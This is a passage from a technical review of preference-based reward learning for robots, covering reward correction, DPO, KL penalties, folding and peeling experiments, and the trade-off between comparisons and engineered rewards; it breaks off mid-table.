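- Removing inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading cue was the spoon's position, which the reward does need.
- Hiding the food from the reward network cut feeding success from 97% to 4% in a configuration that otherwise worked well. A policy trained on the true reward, with the food hidden from it in the same way, still succeeded 99% of the time.
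- A teacher that sampled its answers from Bradley-Terry probabilities mislabelled less than 3% of pairs, yet policy performance dropped sharply while accuracy on new comparisons stayed high.
- On itch scratching, neither more comparisons nor a larger network helped. Adding one input that indicated whether the robot had just made a proper scratch improved performance dramatically.

That last input was engineered. The network already had all the measurements needed to detect a scratch, but it did not learn from comparisons how to combine them, whereas someone who knew the task could write the rule down.

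Noise did more damage in Tien and colleagues' study than in Cao and colleagues', where the same kind of noise did almost no damage on Button-press. The settings differ in several ways. For example, Cao and colleagues' teacher kept judging new behaviour during training, while Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons beforehand.

HalfCheetah was an exception. With at least 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward ranked policies roughly as the true reward did. Tien and colleagues attribute this to a simple true reward that depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. Most of the robot evidence for T-REX and D-REX comes from HalfCheetah and similar running tasks, so that evidence may overstate how reliable rankings would be for feeding someone or using a hammer.

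### Asking for reasons

A judge who explains a choice can rule out some of the wrong explanations. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, attach a short sentence to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses the sentence as follows:

1. A language model with fixed weights turns the sentence into a vector, which defines a direction in the space where the reward network represents runs.
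2. The program splits each run's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder, and calculates a reward from each part.
3. Training requires the part along the direction to account for the judge's choice. In the stricter version, it also pushes the remainders of the two runs towards equal reward, so that they can't explain the choice.

If the reason given for ranking the hammering runs were "the nail goes deeper," the reward for nail depth would have to explain the ranking. Elapsed time would fall mostly into the remainder if the network represents time and depth in different directions.

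The main test used simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each comparison, one run handled the right cube and the other the wrong one. Within each training task, the larger cube was always the same colour, and the test swapped the colours. With two training tasks, picking and placing, a reward learned from comparisons alone predicted 60% of the colour-swapped picking comparisons correctly, and ReCouPLe predicted 82%. For placing, the figures were 82% and 94%. With four training tasks, the gains were mostly smaller, and on pulling ReCouPLe did slightly worse than the reward learned from comparisons alone.

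Camera images worsened the confusion. A reward trained on picking alone, without reasons, got only 17% of the colour-swapped comparisons right, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it was following colour. With four tasks, ReCouPLe reached 96%, compared with 53% for the same training without reasons. In the version without images, ReCouPLe still had 78% accuracy on picking when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason.

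In these experiments, a program rather than a person produced both the choices and the reasons. In the cube tests, the reason was always correct and repeated the word "larger" from the task description, which already told the robot which cube to handle. People may give vague reasons, or may not know why a movement looks wrong. Annotators in Nayak and colleagues' navigation study marked reasons, so collecting them is practical, but that study did not test whether the reasons protected against misleading cues.

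### Rewards for tasks without their own rankings

T-REX, D-REX and B-REX each learn a reward for a single task, so a new task needs new demonstrations and a new ranking. A reward model that takes a task description as input could in principle avoid this. Hwang and colleagues trained such a model on three Meta-World tasks (pushing an object, pushing it around a wall and carrying it over a wall), with 2,000 comparisons and reasons for each. They then tested it on a fourth task, carrying an object with no wall, without training it on any comparisons from that task.

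The stricter version of ReCouPLe predicted 66% of comparisons correctly on the new task, against 55% for a model trained without reasons. Policies trained on its rewards also succeeded more often. But random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the new task was an easier variant of one in the training set. On the harder training task, which involved carrying an object over a wall, the model reached only 65% even with 2,000 comparisons from that task. This accuracy is too low to replace comparisons collected on the target task.

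Vision-language models can also reduce the human work by judging each new task in place of people, but CoRe still needed a new set of machine labels for every task.

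## Correcting a policy trained on demonstrations

Many current manipulation systems have no reward to correct. A person steers the robot through a task, often around a hundred times, and a neural network learns to copy the recorded actions. The policy repeats whatever the demonstrators did, including habits that its user dislikes. Comparisons can still correct the policy, because it can replace the missing base reward.

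Most of the systems below are diffusion policies, which gradually turn random noise, in many small steps, into a short sequence of actions. Different noise produces different actions, so one policy can reproduce several ways of doing a task.

### The starting policy as a base reward

Suppose demonstrators picked up a hammer sometimes by the head and sometimes by the handle, and the trained policy grasps the head with probability 0.8 and the handle with probability 0.2. The user prefers the handle, and a reward fitted to the user's comparisons gives 1 to the handle grasp and 0 to the head grasp. That reward doesn't measure whether the robot hits the nail, so a robot trained on it alone could lose the ability to hammer. The usual safeguard is a penalty for departing from the starting policy.

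Write π₀(x) for the probability that the starting policy picks action x, π(x) for the new policy's probability, r(x) for the preference reward and β for the weight of the penalty. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π(x) − log π₀(x) over the actions that the new policy picks. Training therefore maximises the average of

r(x) − β[log π(x) − log π₀(x)]

Moving one term gives the same quantity in another form:

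[r(x) + β log π₀(x)] − β log π(x)

The average of −log π(x) is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are. Maximising the preference reward minus the penalty is therefore the same as training on r(x) + β log π₀(x) with an entropy bonus of weight β. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that PEBBLE uses, already includes an entropy bonus. The term β log π₀(x) acts as a base reward that nobody wrote by hand. It is close to zero for actions that the starting policy nearly always picks and very negative for those it rarely picks. In a task with many steps, the same holds at each step.

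*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the policy that maximises this objective. Its probabilities are proportional to

π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

With β at 0.5, grasp a keeps its weight of 0.8, and grasp b's weight becomes 0.2 × exp(2) = 1.48. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives b a probability of 0.65. The implicit base reward is −0.11 for a and −0.80 for b, and adding the preference reward raises b to 0.20. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the formula is Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

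The penalty weight β determines how much the comparisons can change the policy. When β is 2, the probability of grasp b reaches only 0.29, and when β is 0.1, it exceeds 0.999. Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *FDPP*, tested the effect of the penalty in simulation. Their robot had to push a T-shaped block to a target while keeping its tool out of one corner of the table. They fine-tuned a diffusion policy on a reward learned from a person's comparisons of 1,024 pairs of images. With a large penalty, the policy barely changed. With a small one, it fitted the preference but got much worse at pushing the block. At the setting they chose, the tool went from never avoiding the corner to always avoiding it, but task success fell from 98% to 90% and the average run became twice as long.

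On a block-stacking task, fine-tuning on a preference for a smaller gap between the blocks' centres cut the final gap from 3.9 cm to 0.9 cm. It also raised the success rate slightly, from 88% to 92%.

### When the starting policy almost never does what the user wants

If the starting policy picks the handle only once in 1,000 attempts, the same preference reward and penalty raise that probability to just 0.7%. Making the two grasps equally likely would take a preference reward of about 3.5. If the starting probability is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, so no finite reward is enough.

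The judge may also never see the grasp, because there is an 82% chance that the robot never grips the handle in 200 recorded attempts. The comparisons would then contain no information about the grasp. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proves a related result, that ordinary imitation sometimes produces a policy that never takes certain actions the demonstrator would have taken, and that fine-tuning on the policy's own attempts then cannot improve it. Making the policy try every action removes this obstacle, but the policy then either performs worse or needs many more attempts to find the useful actions.

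Lowering β does not solve this, because it also weakens the protection for everything the policy does well. Demonstrating the wanted behaviour is a more direct remedy, as in the cloth-folding experiments below.

### Policy customisation without comparisons

An engineer can use the same implicit base reward but specify the correction with a formula instead of comparisons. In policy customisation, a robot with a policy for an old task must satisfy an added reward as well as the old task's reward, which is unknown. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) treats the KL-penalised objective as policy customisation and builds on an earlier method, residual Q-learning.

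The old reward can remain unknown because the old policy contains enough information about it. Suppose π₀ is the best policy for some reward r₀ when training includes an entropy bonus of weight α. In a predictable environment, a standard result is then

α log π₀(x) = r₀(s, x) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the most reward plus entropy bonus that the robot can expect from a state. The last two terms are potential shaping, which does not change the best policy. Training on the added reward plus α log π₀ therefore has the same effect as training on the added reward plus r₀. The engineer can also multiply the old policy's term by a weight ω to make the old task matter more or less, and set the new entropy bonus separately. The KL penalty is the special case in which a single number, β, controls both.

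The method assumes that the starting policy is optimal in this sense, but a policy copied from people may not be. If demonstrators usually gripped the hammer by its head because the head was closer to the arm, the policy would assign that grip a high log-probability, and the method would treat the demonstrators' convenience as a goal. A frozen base reward preserves its demonstrators' mistakes in a similar way.

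*Residual Policy Gradient* used written formulas for its added rewards and tested them on simulated robots, so its results don't show what a judge could contribute. *MEReQ* (2024) comes closer to preference feedback because it infers the added reward from a person's interventions while the robot works, then customises the policy to match.

### Training on comparisons without a separate reward

The formula for the best policy also works in reverse. Given a starting policy and a new one, it yields the preference reward that would have led from one to the other:

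r(b) − r(a) = β[log(π(b) / π₀(b)) − log(π(a) / π₀(a))]

In the grasp example, the right-hand side is 0.5 × [log(0.65 / 0.2) − log(0.35 / 0.8)], which equals the original gap of 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the policy to fit the judge's choices. It does not need a reward network, a simulator or trial and error on the real robot.

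A gap of 1 corresponds to a judge who picks b 73% of the time. If the judge always picks b, training keeps widening the gap, as it does with a residual, so β alone no longer holds the policy near its starting point.

### Safer grasps from 20 rankings

In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) used DPO on a real Franka arm. For each of three tasks, they trained a diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations that deliberately included several ways of doing the task. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by the handle without touching the inside, to hold a bag of chips by its edges without crushing the contents, and to pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl.

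Two hundred human rankings for one task took about a day to collect. The researchers' method, RAPL, needs 20:

1. The user ranks videos of the starting policy.
2. The program adjusts an image-processing network so that videos the user likes about equally produce similar outputs.
3. A new video's reward depends on how closely its frames match those of a preferred video, as measured by the adjusted network.
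4. This reward ranks 200 more sets of attempts automatically, and DPO trains the policy on those rankings.

The user then judged the policy's behaviour good or bad in 15 arrangements of each task. The table shows the share judged good. A "plain reward" is a network that learns to score images directly. The last column uses 100 rankings that the researchers labelled by hand.

| Task | Starting policy | Plain reward, 20 rankings | Plain reward, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 hand-labelled rankings |
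|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Bag of chips | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

RAPL improved on the starting policy in all three tasks and on average matched the hand-labelled rankings. With 15 trials per task, a difference of 0.1 in success rate is only one or two trials, but the rise from 0.2 to 0.8 on the cup task is much larger. The same 20 rankings were almost useless to the plain reward, so the result depends on how RAPL uses the rankings as well as on the rankings themselves.

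The comparisons mainly changed the policy's style and minor aspects of safety, such as hygiene and damage to the chips. Tian and colleagues say the starting policy already completed the tasks, although it sometimes dropped the fork outside the bowl. They do not report task success separately.

The way they ran the policy may have made the change look sharper. The robot sampled 100 plans, grouped them into four types and carried out the most likely type. In the grasp example, the robot would always use grasp a before the correction and grasp b after it, even though the probability of b rose only from 0.2 to 0.65. The procedure suits policies that can already produce the preferred grasp, as these could.

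### Comparing one quality at a time

Annotators can struggle to choose the better clip overall when each is better in a different way. In one clip, a robot moves a slice of toast with its fingers, which is unhygienic, and in another, a robot uses the spatula but drops the toast. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let annotators name the qualities that matter, such as speed, hygiene or smoothness, and choose the better clip for each.

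Their method, FPL, trains a vision-language model to score a run on any named quality. It then fine-tunes a robot policy to imitate all the recorded runs, good and bad, with each run's scores in the prompt. At test time, the user asks for high scores. Because the policy learns only by imitating recorded actions, it stays close to behaviour the robot has already shown, even without a KL penalty. The researchers repeat the cycle with new recordings from the improved policy.

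They tested FPL on a real Franka arm, with 20 runs per method and task. The table gives success rates in percent. "Imitation" copies the original demonstrations, and "filtered imitation" adds the robot's own successful runs. "Overall comparisons" trains the same way as FPL but with a single judgement of quality per pair. It had about as many answers in total as FPL, except on the shorts, where it had fewer but more annotation time.

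| Task | Imitation | Filtered imitation | Overall comparisons | FPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 68 | 65 | 77 | 94 |
| Plate toast | 15 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| Fold shorts | 10 | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 33 | 29 | 19 | 81 |
| Average | 31 | 37 | 34 | 75 |

The bowl task favours FPL, because the other methods had no way to receive the request, and choosing among three bowls at random would succeed a third of the time. Without that task, FPL still has a much higher average success rate than filtered imitation, at 73% against 40%. Training on overall comparisons averages 39%, so asking for more detailed judgements mattered more than asking for any at all.

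FPL also changed how the robot carried out a task. In table setting, policies trained only on success and failure put the plates in the right places but often dropped them, whereas FPL could learn from separate judgements of carefulness. In a simulated task, the demonstrations included fast placements on a left-hand peg but only slow ones on the right. FPL learned to combine speed with right-hand placement, which no demonstrator had done, and took 253 steps on average, compared with 348 for imitation.

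The comparisons took considerable human effort. Annotators compared 239 to 325 pairs of runs for each real task, usually on several qualities. Plating toast produced more than 1,400 judgements under 41 names. Torne and colleagues found that each judgement took a little over half as long as an overall comparison, because annotators could make several judgements from one viewing. Judging a pair on five qualities would therefore take nearly three times as long as comparing it overall.

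When a preference has a clear name, labels can replace comparisons. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains a model on demonstrations labelled with how the person did the task, then uses that model to label demonstrations of a new task. On a real robot, this raised the share of runs that followed the requested style from 52.5% to 92.5%, with similar task success.

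### Folding clothes in a preferred style

People fold the same shirt in different ways, and a robot trained on one way will rarely produce another by chance. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, therefore supplied the preferred behaviour through demonstrations. For each of three garment types and three folding styles, they used 60 of the preferred style and 60 of an unwanted one. The starting policy had learned a third style from 100 demonstrations.

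The researchers tried DPO and three related methods. Their own method, RKO, labels each demonstration as good or bad, so it needs no matched pairs. Training makes good demonstrations more likely than they were under the starting policy and bad ones less likely. It gives extra weight to cases where the camera images from the two styles look alike, because the robot could easily choose the wrong fold in those cases.

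The baseline was an ordinary diffusion policy that imitated the same 60 preferred demonstrations. The score is the share of correct pick-and-place actions, averaged here over the three styles with ten runs each.

| Garment | Imitation of preferred style | DPO | RKO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Sleeves | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| T-shirt | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

RKO beat imitation in all nine combinations of garment and style. The other methods were less consistent, and DPO's overall average was slightly below the baseline's. Scores varied widely from run to run. In a separate test with different numbers of demonstrations, Moletta and colleagues estimated that RKO had an 87% probability of being better than imitation for trousers and 70% for sleeves.

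With RKO, the robot carried out a chosen style more reliably, but the style itself came from the demonstrations, which the baseline also had. RKO also had more data, because it used the unwanted demonstrations and started from a policy for the same garment, while the baseline started from one for a separate folding task. The experiment supports reusing old demonstrations as examples of what to avoid, but it cannot separate the effect of the good and bad labels from that of the additional data.

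### Correcting the actions

A correction can also apply to the policy's actions instead of its reward. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) froze a policy trained on demonstrations and added a small network that adjusts each movement. The network learns from the differences between the recorded actions and the policy's own, with more weight on actions that led to better peeling. Instead of making comparisons, an expert rated the thickness of the peel at each moment and the quality of the whole peel.

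Peeling success rose from 60% to 100% on apples and from 80% to 100% on potatoes, compared with the frozen policy alone. Each figure comes from five trials, so the gains amount to two more apples and one more potato peeled successfully. Average quality scores, out of 9, rose from 3.8 to 7.1 on apples and from 5.9 to 7.3 on potatoes. On apples, fine-tuning on the overall ratings alone reduced success to zero, and fine-tuning on thickness alone reduced it to 40%. The overall ratings helped only when combined with a detailed measure of what the knife was doing at each moment.

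## Whether comparisons add value beyond engineering alone

When a robot learned to peel apples, an expert's overall ratings helped only alongside a measurement of the peel's thickness. Many of the methods so far have a similar structure, in which a judge supplements a reward or a policy that already covers most of the task. This suggests that the realistic role for comparisons in robotics is to correct an existing reward, not to replace it. The case for that role depends on four claims:

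1. Engineers can write a reward that is roughly right but not one that is complete.
2. The remaining error is simpler to learn than the whole reward.
3. Comparisons remove the error more cheaply than another round of engineering.
4. No other kind of correction does it better.

### Written rewards are useful but incomplete

Most engineers design rewards by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight driving studies whose researchers described their process. Those researchers wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, trained a policy, and changed the weights or features until the car drove acceptably.

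Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its reward has just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted. And 68% overfitted the reward to their algorithm or its settings, so that a different reward would have worked better across a wider range of settings.

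The experts tended to score each situation by how good it looked, whereas the algorithm adds the scores up. Suppose an expert gives 1 point for each step on which the agent is fed, 0.5 if it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 if it is both hungry and thirsty. Each number looks sensible, but together they can lead the agent never to eat. If a 20-step trip to the food and back includes 5 fed steps, 5 steps of hunger alone, and 10 hungry and thirsty steps, it earns 7.5 points, while drinking at the water for 20 steps earns 10. Anyone comparing the two runs would choose the one in which the agent eats.

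Rewards for real robots have many more numbers. The engineered reward in Chen, Lin and colleagues' *MAPL* (2026) for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, has ten terms. Two reward matching the commanded speeds, one rewards long steps, and seven penalise vertical motion, tilting, joint torque, joint acceleration, leg collisions, exceeding joint limits and jerky actions. The weights range in size from 10 for exceeding a joint limit to 0.00000025 for joint acceleration. The task does not determine the right weight for torque. In *PTRL* (2025), Huang, Sun and colleagues trained the same robot with the same weights on speed, vertical motion and tilting, but their weight on torque was 20 times as large.

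Engineers can sometimes write down style as well. Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025), in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, wanted a humanoid to walk naturally without copying recordings of people. Biomechanics research had found that people swing their arms to cancel the twist produced by their legs, so they added the term

−L² − 0.4 × (L_left − L_right)²

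where L is the whole body's angular momentum about the vertical axis, and L_left and L_right are the contributions of the two arms. With this and other terms drawn from biomechanics, a real Unitree G1 stood, walked and came smoothly to a stop. Nobody had to compare clips. But this approach requires someone to have already worked out what makes a walk look natural.

Without such knowledge, even designers of widely used benchmarks can write rewards that favor unnatural behavior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, examined 67 trained policies for HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple scripts that earned about as much reward for walking and crawling. One made the robot hop while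 facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place.

Comparisons are better suited to correcting an unnatural walk than to correcting excessive force. In another simulated task, a robot scratched a patient's itch and scored well while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A judge watching a video might never notice this, but an engineer who did could penalise the force with one line of code, because the simulator measures it. Anyone can see that a humanoid is hopping backwards, but it is harder to write a formula for a natural walk.

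There is strong evidence that written rewards are incomplete, but weaker evidence that they are usually roughly right, since about half of the experts failed to correctly specify the reward for a simple grid game using four numbers.

### When the error is simpler than the reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that a written reward can cause very poor behaviour even if it needs correcting at only a few steps. In the tomato grid, for example, the correction mainly has to remove the reward for standing at the sprinkler.

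Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, show how hard it is to learn a whole reward from human judgements. They converted people's ratings of two simulated robots into comparisons, averaging 5,700 per person for Hopper and 9,900 for Reacher, and trained neural networks on them to predict reward. Policies trained on the learned rewards reached average returns of about 1,000 on Hopper, against 2,540 with the true reward. On Reacher, where scores closer to zero are better, they reached −23 at best, against −3.5. A little over 140 rated clips can form 9,900 pairs, so the comparisons overlap heavily and contain much less information than the same number of independent comparisons would.

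In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, the researchers supplied eight features and learned only their weights. With 148 human comparisons, the lander landed on the target in 50% of attempts using the standard cross-entropy loss and 70% using the researchers' own loss, compared with 100% using the benchmark's engineered reward. A modest number of comparisons may not be enough to find good weights, even when an engineer has identified every relevant quantity.

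A correction can also be more complicated than the true reward. If the true reward rises smoothly as the hammer approaches the nail, but the written reward adds unjustified bonuses of 0.2 at 20, 10 and 5 centimetres, the correction needs three sharp steps to cancel them. Language models often write rewards with thresholds like these. GPT-5 wrote piecewise rewards for Cao and colleagues, but the residual still worked well with them. The residual network receives the base reward's value as an input, which may have helped because it can reveal where a jump occurs.

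The claim fails more clearly when the written reward contains no useful information. Reward repair did not recover in the tomato grid when a random network replaced the written reward, and a reward with the wrong sign slowed the residual method on one task. The claim also fails if the correction depends on something the network cannot work out from its inputs. In Tien and colleagues' itch-scratching task, more comparisons did not help, but adding one engineered input did.

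Cao and colleagues' Button-press tests with fewer answers are some of the best evidence that a useful base makes learning easier. But the base also guided the robot towards the button, which gave the judge better clips to compare. A cleaner test would train both a correction and a complete reward on the same clips and answers, to show whether the correction itself is easier to learn.

### The equal-effort experiment

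To test whether comparisons use people's time more efficiently than engineering, an experimenter could start with a written reward that makes a robot misbehave. One group of engineers would spend two hours editing the reward. Another group would spend two hours comparing clips of the robot, and an algorithm would learn a correction from their answers. Both groups would have the same number of training runs, and the robot's intended users would then judge the results without knowing which method produced them.

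The engineers should watch the same clips as the other group. Otherwise, the experiment could not separate the benefit of answering questions from the benefit of watching the robot. A third group could describe the problem to a language model and let it edit the code. The experimenter should also count the time each method takes to set up, since a learned correction requires a comparison interface, suitable network settings and sometimes a reference policy.

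Muslimani and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Lunar Lander. They asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to tune the eight weights of its reward to match the preferences of one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of clips. Each practitioner could watch 15 of those pairs. Five practitioners saw how their weights scored the clips. The other six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how well the reward's rankings agree with the researcher's choices.

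| How the weights were set | Landings on target |
|---|---|
| By hand, without the alignment score | 20% |
| By hand, with the alignment score | 63% |
| Learned from 148 comparisons, cross-entropy loss | 50% |
| Learned from 148 comparisons, the researchers' loss | 70% |
| The benchmark's engineered reward | 100% |

The better of the two learned versions significantly outperformed the weights that people set without the score, but not those set with it. Individual results varied widely. For the five people without the score, the reported average and standard error are both 0.20, which is possible only if one person's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did.

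The practitioners adjusted the weights 50 times on average without the score and 44 times with it. Making the 148 comparisons would have taken 25 to 49 minutes, at 10 to 20 seconds per answer. The study did not give the two approaches equal time. It also did not let the practitioners train an agent to see what their weights would do, because training would have taken too long. Engineers normally rely on that step, so the study probably underestimates how well they can do.

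Engineers can also use comparisons to test a reward, by computing its alignment score, without training anything on the answers. An engineer can change a weight and immediately see whether the new reward matches more of the person's choices. An earlier study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), examined a simpler version of this task, in which practitioners chose between two finished rewards.

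In the same 2026 paper, comparisons improved an engineered reward in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. The default reward gives progress along the track a weight of 1. Muslimani and colleagues adjusted only this weight, using 1,429 pairs of laps that they labelled by lap time. Their method raised the weight to 7, and the average lap time fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. But an engineer could have tried weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four training runs without any comparisons.

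The standard cross-entropy loss lowered the weight to 0.5 and produced slower laps than the default. Some pairs contradicted the reward whatever its weight, and these pairs cancelled out the influence of the others. The researchers' loss limits this effect:

loss = 1 − average of tanh(α × (return of preferred run − return of other run))

where α controls how sensitive the loss is to the gap. If the reward ranks a pair confidently in the wrong order, the tanh function is nearly flat and the pair has almost no influence. This protects against mistaken labels, but it could be a serious drawback when correcting an exploit. Suppose a handle strike scores 4 points more than the taps that the person prefers. With α at 1, the slope of this loss is about 0.001, compared with 0.98 for cross-entropy, so the learner would largely ignore the very error it needs to fix.

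Whether comparisons save time probably depends on whether someone can describe the problem. In the tomato grid, a person would need hours to make the comparisons for two rounds of reward repair, while an engineer who saw the robot standing at the sprinkler could in minutes remove the reward for standing there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conjecture, however, that manual editing is slow and requires expertise many people lack. Their experiments do not include a human engineer.

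Comparisons are more promising for problems that people recognise but cannot describe. In Clark and colleagues' gait study, ranking a few clips worked better than explaining to GPT-4 what was wrong, although an engineer had already identified which numbers to adjust.

### Correcting the robot's actions

A person who sees a mistake can also show the robot what it should have done. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) combines such corrections with a written reward. The person watches a short clip, picks a moment and supplies a better action, or makes no correction if every action was good.

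Asking a person to correct one action in a clip can provide much more information than asking them to compare two clips. If a clip has ten steps and the robot has five possible actions at each step, the person can choose from 40 corrections or make none. Their answer could therefore provide up to 5.4 bits, while a choice between two clips provides at most one.

The method, ICoPro, works with Q(s, a), the total future reward that the robot expects after taking action a in state s. It repeats three steps:

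1. The robot acts, and the person corrects some of its actions.
2. The program adjusts Q until the corrected actions usually have the highest values.
3. The program trains Q on the written reward while continuing to enforce the corrections. In states that nobody has labelled, it also encourages agreement with a recent copy of the network, which makes training more stable.

To enforce a correction, the program minimises

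max over a of [Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, corrected action)

The margin is zero for the corrected action and a fixed positive number for every other action. Suppose the margin is 1, and Q is 5 for gripping the hammer's head and 4 for gripping the handle. If the person chooses the handle, the loss is max(5 + 1, 4) − 4 = 2. The loss falls to zero once Q for the handle is at least 1 higher than Q for the head.

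Jiang and colleagues argue that the written reward and the person's feedback are likely to be wrong in different situations, so each can compensate for the other. In Atari games and simulated highway driving, their method matched human preferences better than the alternatives and needed less data. They did not test it on a physical robot, and it requires a finite list of actions, so it would need changes to control an arm whose joints can move at any speed.

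Corrections also require the person to know a better action. Someone may see that a robot dog looks nervous without knowing how its twelve joints should move. An arm is easier to correct because the person can push it. In Mehta and Losey's simulations, demonstrations with physical corrections led to better behaviour than demonstrations with comparisons. Comparisons may therefore not be the best option for an arm that is slow and safe enough to touch.

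### Success detectors and rewritten code

A success detector only checks whether the robot has finished the task, so it is often easier to specify than a full reward, but it gives the robot little guidance along the way. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, training with the benchmark's success signal gave an average success rate of 69.6% on seven tasks, and the robot never learned to insert a peg. A detector that checks only the nail would also accept a strike with the hammer's handle.

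Language models can turn such a signal into a more detailed reward by writing and revising reward programs, as in Eureka. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six methods of this kind under matched conditions and tested 30 possible improvements. Only four clearly helped, including keeping the best policy from each training run and giving the language model a summary of the feedback. Later rounds of revision helped less, probably because the language models mainly adjusted the weights of existing reward terms instead of adding new terms.

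The researchers then combined several simple improvements in a method called ERA-U, which uses a vision-language model to rate how much of a task the robot has completed. ERA-U doesn't use the benchmark's score, yet it outperformed most earlier methods that do. Across 21 tasks, this kind of automated engineering is a serious competitor to learning corrections from comparisons.

None of the methods consistently produced behaviour that was both successful and natural in the humanoid tasks or in simulated patient care. The two raters were members of the research team, but the failures were obvious. On the humanoid tasks, 70 of 73 ratings gave the lowest possible score for naturalness. However, ERA-U selects rewards by task completion, so the language model received no feedback on how the robot moved. Given feedback that the robot was hopping backwards, a model might well write a suitable penalty.

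Judging completion from video has limits too. The raters' scores correlated with the benchmark's at 0.78 on Meta-World's arm tasks, 0.36 on the care tasks and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. Contact force and exact speed are hard to see in a video, and switching from ratings to comparisons would not solve that.

Rewriting code and comparing clips can also be combined. Ni and colleagues' CoRe uses comparisons to choose among reward programs, and REvolve, an earlier code-writing method, uses human preferences for this. This may be more practical than training a residual network because an engineer can read the resulting code and check what changed.

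### Learning locomotion from comparisons alone

MAPL provides the strongest evidence against starting from an engineered reward. It trains a simulated Go2 to follow speed commands on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, using a reward learned entirely from comparisons. GPT-5-mini labels each pair of runs, judging separately which robot followed the command more accurately, which was more stable and which moved more smoothly. A network learns a score for each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the three scores with fixed weights.

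With 500 pairs of runs, MAPL's policies followed speed commands as well as those trained on the ten-term engineered reward, and better on some terrains. They also kept the body closer to the desired height and angle on flat ground. Policies trained on rewards that a language model wrote as code did worse on every terrain.

When GPT-5-mini gave a single overall verdict, it agreed with the engineered reward on 63% of pairs. When it judged each criterion separately, with several queries per pair, it agreed with the corresponding parts of that reward on 88% of pairs for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. LAPP, an earlier method that learns from overall verdicts, normally adds its learned reward to an engineered one. Chen and colleagues removed the engineered part to make the comparison fair, and LAPP failed to produce a useful policy. This supports the case for keeping a base reward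 when the judge gives only an overall verdict.

MAPL rewards each step by the change in the combined score σ from one state to the next. This can be split into two parts:

σ(s′) − σ(s) = [γσ(s′) − σ(s)] + (1 − γ)σ(s′)

The part in square brackets is potential shaping, which does not change the best policy. The rest is the original score multiplied by a constant. So a robot trained on the change in score has, in principle, the same goal as one trained on the score itself, but MAPL learned much faster and performed better with the change in score.

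MAPL removes the need to write formulas, but it still depends on engineering because someone has to know what good walking involves and describe it in words. Chen and colleagues chose the three criteria and told GPT-5-mini to prefer a steady height, little tilting, small changes in action and few stumbles. The engineered reward already covers most of these preferences. The researchers also set the weights by hand and increased the weight on smoothness for stairs and obstacles.

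The comparisons also replace some formulas that are easy to write. A program can calculate the difference between the robot's actual and commanded speeds exactly, while GPT-5-mini ranked 12% of pairs incorrectly on that criterion. MAPL's advantage is convenience, unless the criteria include something nobody can calculate.

All the tests were in simulation. MAPL's three criteria do not include joint torque or joint limits, which the engineered reward penalises and which matter on a physical robot. Omitting those penalties might make speed commands easier to follow. A hardware test would show whether MAPL's policies are practical as well as accurate.

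### The main studies side by side

The table lists MAPL and the main studies that combine comparisons with an existing reward or policy. A dash means no comparable figure is available. The measures differ between rows, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Study and measure | Base only | Comparisons only | Both | Well-engineered reward | Source of labels | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
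| Cao and colleagues, success averaged over training on five tasks | At most 60% on one task | 64% | 78% | 89% | Program | Franka arm |
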